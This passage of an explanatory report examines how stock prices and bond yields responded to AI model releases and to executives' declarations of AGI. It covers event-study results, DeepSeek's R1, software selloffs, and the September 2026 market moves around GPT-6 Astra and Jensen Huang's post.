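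They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of AI use. They then used the previous 13 weeks of data to estimate how much each company's shares tended to rise when AI use grew unusually fast, after allowing for movements in the overall market. They call this estimate the company's AI beta. Each week they sorted about 3,400 companies into five groups by AI beta and compared the top group with the bottom one.

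Thirteen weeks is a short period for estimating a beta, so many of the individual figures must be imprecise. Some of the rankings also look odd. Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest average AI beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The travel company Expedia ranked near the top, while AMD, which makes AI chips, ranked near the bottom. The average for technology companies was close to zero.

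Borri and colleagues identified 29 releases by five "frontier" developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other companies. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, they did not count xAI among the leading labs.

The table shows how far the top group outperformed the bottom one from the day of a release to the fifth trading day after it. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. With this many events, a result is significant at the 5% level if the t-statistic is above about 2, and at the 10% level if it is above 1.7.

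| Adjusted for | Frontier releases | t-statistic | Other releases | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73% | 3.31 | 0.98% | 2.60 |
| The market | 1.23% | 2.12 | 0.71% | 1.75 |
| Market, size and cheapness | 0.73% | 1.37 | 0.43% | 1.37 |
| Five factors | 0.75% | 1.39 | 0.24% | 0.71 |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% | 1.80 | 0.25% | 0.72 |

Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. Adjusting for it makes sense here because the top group's shares had gained about 14% over most of the previous year, compared with 3% for the bottom group.

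The unadjusted gap of 1.7% around frontier releases is highly significant, but the fullest adjustment reduces it to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The gap is not significant when adjusted for three or five factors, and the fully adjusted results for two shorter windows are not significant either.

Frontier releases appear to affect share prices more than other releases do. After the fullest adjustment, the difference is 0.68 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.62 if the two sets of releases are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

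Some windows also contain other large events. Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday, so its window began on Monday, April 7, 2025. Two days later, US shares rose by more than 9% after President Trump paused most of his new tariffs. If the top group beat the bottom group by 15% in that window, that window alone would add half a percentage point to the unadjusted average. Some windows overlap, as they did in the bond studies. OpenAI and Google released models on consecutive days in May 2024, so those two events are nearly the same observation.

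The top group also beat the bottom group in weeks without a frontier release, by an average of 0.34%, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period. About 26 of the 108 weeks contained a frontier release, so the other weeks account for a little over 40% of the total gain. Also excluding weeks with other companies' releases barely changes the 0.34% figure, but it is then significant only at the 10% level.

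In six trading days without a release, the top group would normally have gained about 0.4% on the bottom group, so the unadjusted 1.7% shouldn't all be attributed to releases. The gains outside release periods also suggest that investors learn about AI gradually, perhaps by seeing companies use it more or by hearing about a model before it comes out. Borri and colleagues found that the gap began to open before frontier releases, and bond yields also began to fall before them.

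Alternatively, shares with high AI betas may be riskier, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. Some of the gain would then be a normal reward for risk rather than a sign that investors had become more optimistic about AI. Borri and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. Two years of unusually fast change in AI is too short a period to choose between them.

Borri and colleagues describe their results as similar to those of Eisfeldt and colleagues, but the two teams define "exposed" differently. When Borri and colleagues converted their company figures to occupation figures, the correlation with existing measures of AI exposure, including Eisfeldt's, was below 0.08. Both teams find that some companies' shares outperform others around releases, but they disagree about which companies.

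### DeepSeek, January 2025

The most dramatic reaction to a model followed DeepSeek's release of R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later, on January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. The S&P 500 fell by only about 1.5%, and the shares of Apple, Meta and Salesforce rose.

The usual explanation is that R1 seemed to show that labs could build and run good models with far less computing power, which would hurt a company that sells chips and help companies that use AI. This explanation fits that day's price movements, including the rise in some large technology companies' shares.

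Nvidia's 17% fall was too large to be ordinary noise. If its shares typically move twice as much as the market, the market's 1.5% fall explains three percentage points of the drop. The other 14 are more than four times a daily standard deviation of 3%. A single event can be convincing if the price change is this large, but it can't show how investors usually react to new models.

The delay is harder to explain. R1 had been public for a week, and DeepSeek had released V3, the model it was based on, in late December. Investors may have needed time to work out how the models might affect chip sales, or they may have started paying attention only when DeepSeek's app became popular in the US. Either explanation casts doubt on the assumption that investors react quickly, which is why researchers measure price changes over short windows.

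The choice of date is also difficult, because a researcher who used January 27 would be picking it for the fall in prices. Borri and colleagues list both dates in their calendar but use only the release date, January 20, in their event study. That day was a public holiday in the US, so their window starts on January 21, and January 27 is the fourth trading day after that. Their six-day window therefore includes the fall, but their two shorter windows, which end on January 22, do not.

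Nvidia's fall could also distort Andrews and Farboodi's results. Their main list includes a Google model released on January 30, three trading days after the fall, so their regression could attribute part of the fall to the days before that release.

R1 also shows that progress in AI is not always good news for Nvidia. A model that needs more chips helps the company, but an equally capable model that needs fewer may hurt it, so these reactions could cancel out when averaged across releases.

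### Software shares, early 2026

In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One handled legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by more than 10%. Investors seem to have feared that customers would use a general AI agent instead of paying for specialised software.

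The add-ons were new products built on an existing model, so a study of model releases would not count them as an event. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5, which Borri and colleagues include in their calendar. But their earliest window opens one trading day before a release, too late to include the fall on February 3. Anyone studying the effect of AI on software companies would need a separate list of product launches.

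The evidence that the add-ons caused the fall is weaker than the evidence that DeepSeek caused Nvidia's. Software shares had already been falling in January, and many companies were reporting results at the time. The timing and the types of companies whose shares fell make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the fall the add-ons caused.

If the explanation is right, investors had changed their minds about how AI would affect this kind of company. Sellers of software and data, such as Intuit and S&P Global, were among the most exposed companies in Eisfeldt and colleagues' ranking. In 2022, highly exposed companies' share prices tended to rise because investors expected AI to reduce the companies' own staff costs. By 2026, investors were also asking whether AI would replace what the companies sold. A measure based only on employees' tasks can't distinguish these two effects,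 so it can identify companies that AI is likely to affect but not whether their shares will rise or fall.

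## Did declarations of AGI move share prices?

Share prices did not clearly react to any declaration of AGI. When the New York stock market reopened after Jensen Huang's post of September 6, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by about 2%, an ordinary daily change. Some other AI shares rose sharply, but investors were also responding to a new model, business deals and a war.

No published event study appears to have examined declarations separately from model releases. Borri and colleagues built their calendar around releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closer. It includes an illustrative test of "AI-agent capability shocks", which are public disclosures that change what investors think AI agents can do, but its events date from early 2026 and none is a declaration of AGI. The evidence on declarations is therefore limited to a handful of cases.

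### September 2026, day by day

Greg Brockman spoke of the "AGI era" on Thursday, September 3, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose 1.8% that day and the S&P 500 rose 1.1%. Nvidia had just said it would buy the AI platform Hugging Face for $13 billion, and a Federal Reserve governor's remarks had made a rise in interest rates seem less likely. *Dow Jumps 624 Points as Treasury Yields, Rate-Hike Odds Drop* (Venema, 2026) also credits good results from the software company Snowflake. Because Brockman spoke at the launch, daily prices can't separate the effect of his remarks from the effect of the release.

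On Friday the government reported that employers had added 162,000 jobs in August, about three times as many as economists had forecast. Traders raised the odds of a September rate increase from 49% to 58%, according to Kiplinger, and shares fell slightly.

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on Sunday. US markets were closed on Monday for Labor Day, so investors in Asia could respond first. In Seoul, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix rose 8.1% and Samsung Electronics rose 5.3% (Kageyama, 2026, *Asian shares are mixed as chipmaker shares rally in Tokyo and Seoul*). *Asian Shares Mostly Higher On Tech Boost* (RTTNews, 2026) attributes the rally in Korean chip shares to the release of Astra. Traders cited in Gosenheimer's *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Kräftiger Kursschub in Seoul* also attributed it to the release, because they thought the model could speed up the adoption of AI and sustain demand for computing equipment.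 None of these reports mentions Huang's post.

The timing doesn't fit the release perfectly, because the Seoul market was open on Friday, after Astra came out. Korean investors may have needed the weekend to study the model, or Huang's post may have drawn their attention to it. Monday was also the Korean market's third straight day of gains, so some of the reaction may have come earlier.

New York markets reopened on Tuesday, September 8. Nvidia fell 2%, SoftBank gained 2% and the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15%, according to Roytburg. CoreWeave closed up only 11.7%, according to finanzen.at's *Why CoreWeave Stock Soared 12% Today* (2026). Prices in Sanders's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Trading Up 11.7%* (2026) imply that it was up as much as 17% during the day, so Roytburg's 15% was probably an intraday figure.

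| Trading day in New York | AGI news | Other news | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Ten-year US yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, September 3 | Astra released; Brockman's remarks | Fed governor's remarks; Nvidia's purchase; Snowflake's results | +1.1% | +1.4% | 4.77% |
| Friday, September 4 | None | Strong jobs report | −0.4% | −0.3% | 4.78% |
| Tuesday, September 8 | First session after Huang's post | Attacks on Saudi oil facilities; Amazon's chip deal with Qualcomm; OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | −0.6% | −0.3% | 4.79% |

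### How big a reaction could one day reveal?

Suppose Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market. The S&P 500's fall of 0.6% on September 8 would then account for 1.2 percentage points of Nvidia's 2% fall, leaving an abnormal return of about −0.8%. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, one at least that large in either direction would occur on roughly three days in four. Nvidia's shares had also fallen 1.5% on September 1, with no declaration to explain it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Stocks slip on Wall Street under pressure from higher oil prices* (2026).

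A power calculation gives the number of events needed to detect an effect of a given size. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80%. With a 5% significance level, the number of separate events is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily abnormal return and δ is the size of the effect. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. With σ at 2.5% and δ at 1%, the required sample size is about 49.

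| Number of declarations | Smallest average effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 49 | 1.0% |

A single declaration would have to move Nvidia's share price by about 7% for a study to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The 17% fall in Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek's model in January 2025 was well above that threshold. Huang's post did not produce a reaction on that scale, but it could have raised or lowered the price by 2% or 3% without anyone being able to tell.

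At three declarations a year, reaching 49 would take about 16 years, and investors would presumably pay less attention to each one. Measuring price changes over a shorter window would help more. If the noise is spread evenly over the 13 half-hours of a US trading day, its standard deviation over one half-hour is about 0.7%, and four events would be enough to detect a 1% effect. But this works only for declarations made while markets are open, which excludes Huang's Sunday post, and only if investors respond within 30 minutes.

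His claim on Lex Fridman's podcast has the same drawback, because the interview also came out on a Sunday, March 22, 2026 (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*). Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% afterwards. Two small falls are weak evidence that such declarations hurt Nvidia's share price.

### Disbelief or anticipation?

Roytburg concludes that investors either don't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. Nvidia's share price would stay flat in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

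Investors had reasons to discount the claim, since Huang's company sells AI chips and he gave no definition of AGI. They had also heard similar remarks from him in March and August, so share prices could already have reflected the fact that he held this opinion, even if investors disagreed with it.

The level of interest rates is more informative. If investors already expected AGI to transform the economy, real rates should have been very high before Huang wrote. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the growth some AI executives predict would "just swamp everything else" in real rates. Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of that rise to spending on data centres, which is about 2% of GDP a year, and thinks Astra added little.

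The ten-year yield rose by only one basis point on September 8, from 4.78% to 4.79%, according to Newsday (2026). Under the interest-rate equation with γ at 1, the yield should have risen by about 5.5 basis points if investors had come to think that growth was even one percentage point more likely to jump soon from 2% to 10%. Rising oil prices and talk of a Fed rate increase were also pushing yields up that day, which leaves even less of the rise to attribute to Huang's post. There was no sign of a large effect, though other news could have hidden a small one.

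A longer window would not help with a single event. By September 29, 15 trading days after the first New York session following the post, the ten-year yield had reached 5.25%, its highest since 2002. It had risen 46 basis points since September 8, more than four times the size of the average fall that Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases. The Los Angeles Times' *Stocks slip on Wall Street as rising Treasury yields pressure the market* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to oil prices and the US war with Iran. Someone who ignored the war might mistake the rise for evidence that investors had come to expect an AI boom.

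So investors had probably not priced in an economic transformation. They may well have priced in years of high profits for Nvidia, which assumes much less. Two weeks before Roytburg's article, the company had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Nvidia is "so good that nobody believes it can continue". If he is right, investors doubt how long Nvidia's growth can last, and more praise for its chips would not change their minds.

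Halperin also doubts that a true declaration should lift Nvidia's shares, because higher interest rates would tend to lower their price, and fear of cyberattacks or something worse could drive investors into government bonds or gold. He called stocks "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". This is a good reason not to treat a 2% fall as evidence of what investors think about AGI, but it also means that almost any movement in Nvidia's price would be compatible with investors believing Huang.

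### The model or the statement?

The clearest pattern on September 8 was that software shares fell while chip shares rose. Salesforce and Intuit fell about 4% and ServiceNow fell 5%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026), while Intel rose 9%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, said Astra had "reignited the software disruption fears" and revived a trend in which chip and data-centre shares do well and software shares do poorly.

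Investors could have reached this view by looking at what Astra does. A model that operates ordinary office programs may replace some specialised software, and it needs chips to run, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Gosenheimer reports that the bank Nomura pointed to Astra's ability to handle complex tasks, adapt to unfamiliar situations and work for longer as an agent. In his post, Huang added his opinion and some information about chips, including that 400,000 more would come online. That information concerned Nvidia's own products, so any benefit should have shown up first in Nvidia's shares, but they fell.

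Investors may have reacted to the model itself, with the declaration adding little or nothing. The evidence for this comes partly from explanations that journalists and traders gave within hours, which are often guesses. Software shares had also done well on the day of the release, helped by Snowflake, and fell only on the next two trading days. But this explanation needs fewer assumptions than the others, since it doesn't require investors to have any view about whether Astra is AGI.

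### Companies tied to OpenAI

Luria thinks the market did respond, and that Nvidia's was the wrong share price to check. He pointed out that shares had risen in SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, the companies that depend most on OpenAI. He said Astra had given OpenAI the leading model for the first time in about a year. In his view, traders sell Nvidia shares to raise money when they want to buy a stock like CoreWeave.

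His explanation is also about the release, because a better model makes it more likely that OpenAI can pay for the computing power it has ordered, whether or not the model is AGI.

The price changes fit his explanation only loosely. CoreWeave had no news of its own on September 8, but finanzen.at attributes its rise to a partnership between Palantir and Nebius, which also rents out computing power, and to other news that lifted the whole sector. SoftBank's 2% move is small for a share that can lose more than 10% in a day. Chip makers with no special connection to OpenAI also rose, including the Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia, which had gained 9.3% on Monday.

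Microsoft's shares fell 1.1% on September 8, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Start Week Lower* (2026). This is only weak evidence against Luria. After the restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, while Microsoft itself was worth over $4 trillion. On those figures, a 10% rise in OpenAI's value would add only about 0.3% to Microsoft's, and fears about software could easily outweigh that gain.

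Luria's point about Nvidia is also hard to test with prices alone. He attributes the stock's fall to traders selling it to buy something better, but he could have attributed a rise to Astra too. Trading records showing the same funds selling Nvidia and buying CoreWeave would support him.

### News that changed a contract or a plan

Shares have moved more noticeably when news about AGI or the pace of AI also changed what a company would own, earn or spend. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the agreement that extended Microsoft's rights beyond any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's shares rose about 2% that day, according to Fortune, adding roughly $80 billion to the company's market value.

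The AGI terms were only part of that news, which also settled Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and included a large cloud order. The companies had been negotiating for most of a year, so investors probably expected some of this. And if Microsoft's daily standard deviation is 1.5%, its shares move by 2% or more on nearly one day in five. The rise is consistent with investors valuing the longer rights, but nobody can say how much of it came from the AGI terms.

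SoftBank provides a stronger contrast. Its shares closed 10.7% lower on September 14, 2026, eight days after Huang's post, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. The weekend before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman had supported him. Chan (2026), in *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*, links the fall to these statements. *SoftBank-Aktie unter Druck* (2026) gives more weight to an interview in which Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026.

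The delayed listing may explain most of SoftBank's fall. In June, when there was no call for a slowdown, its shares lost 12.5% in a day on a report of a delay, according to The Business Times' *Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks on OpenAI IPO delay report* (2026). But SK Hynix and Kioxia also lost about 6% on September 14, and they have much less to gain from an OpenAI listing than from continued spending on chips, so investors seem to have taken the talk of slowing down seriously too.

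If SoftBank's shares have a standard deviation of 4% a day, a fall of 10.7% would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 100. Executives can evidently move AI shares when they say something that implies a change in plans. By September, a declaration of AGI no longer altered OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and neither Brockman nor Huang said that it would change their companies' plans.

### What a prediction market could add

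A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when OpenAI announces AGI and trades at 40 cents, traders put the chance at about 40%. Such a price would help researchers estimate how much investors had already priced in. Suppose OpenAI then makes the announcement and a related company's shares rise by 3%. The announcement raised the probability from 40% to 100%, so the 3% rise reflects only 60% of its full effect, which is about 5% of the share price.

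This works badly when traders already expect the announcement. If the contract traded at 95 cents, the same 5% difference would move the shares by only 0.25%, a tenth of Nvidia's assumed daily noise.

Whether a contract paid out would depend heavily on its wording. Brockman gave only a personal opinion, which might have triggered a payout on September 3 if the contract covered any statement by a senior executive, but not if it required an official company announcement. Huang's post should not count in either case, since he doesn't work for OpenAI.

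Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, which people trade with play money, is a poor substitute. Its criteria include assembling a model car, so its price depends on progress in robotics as well as on what the labs announce.
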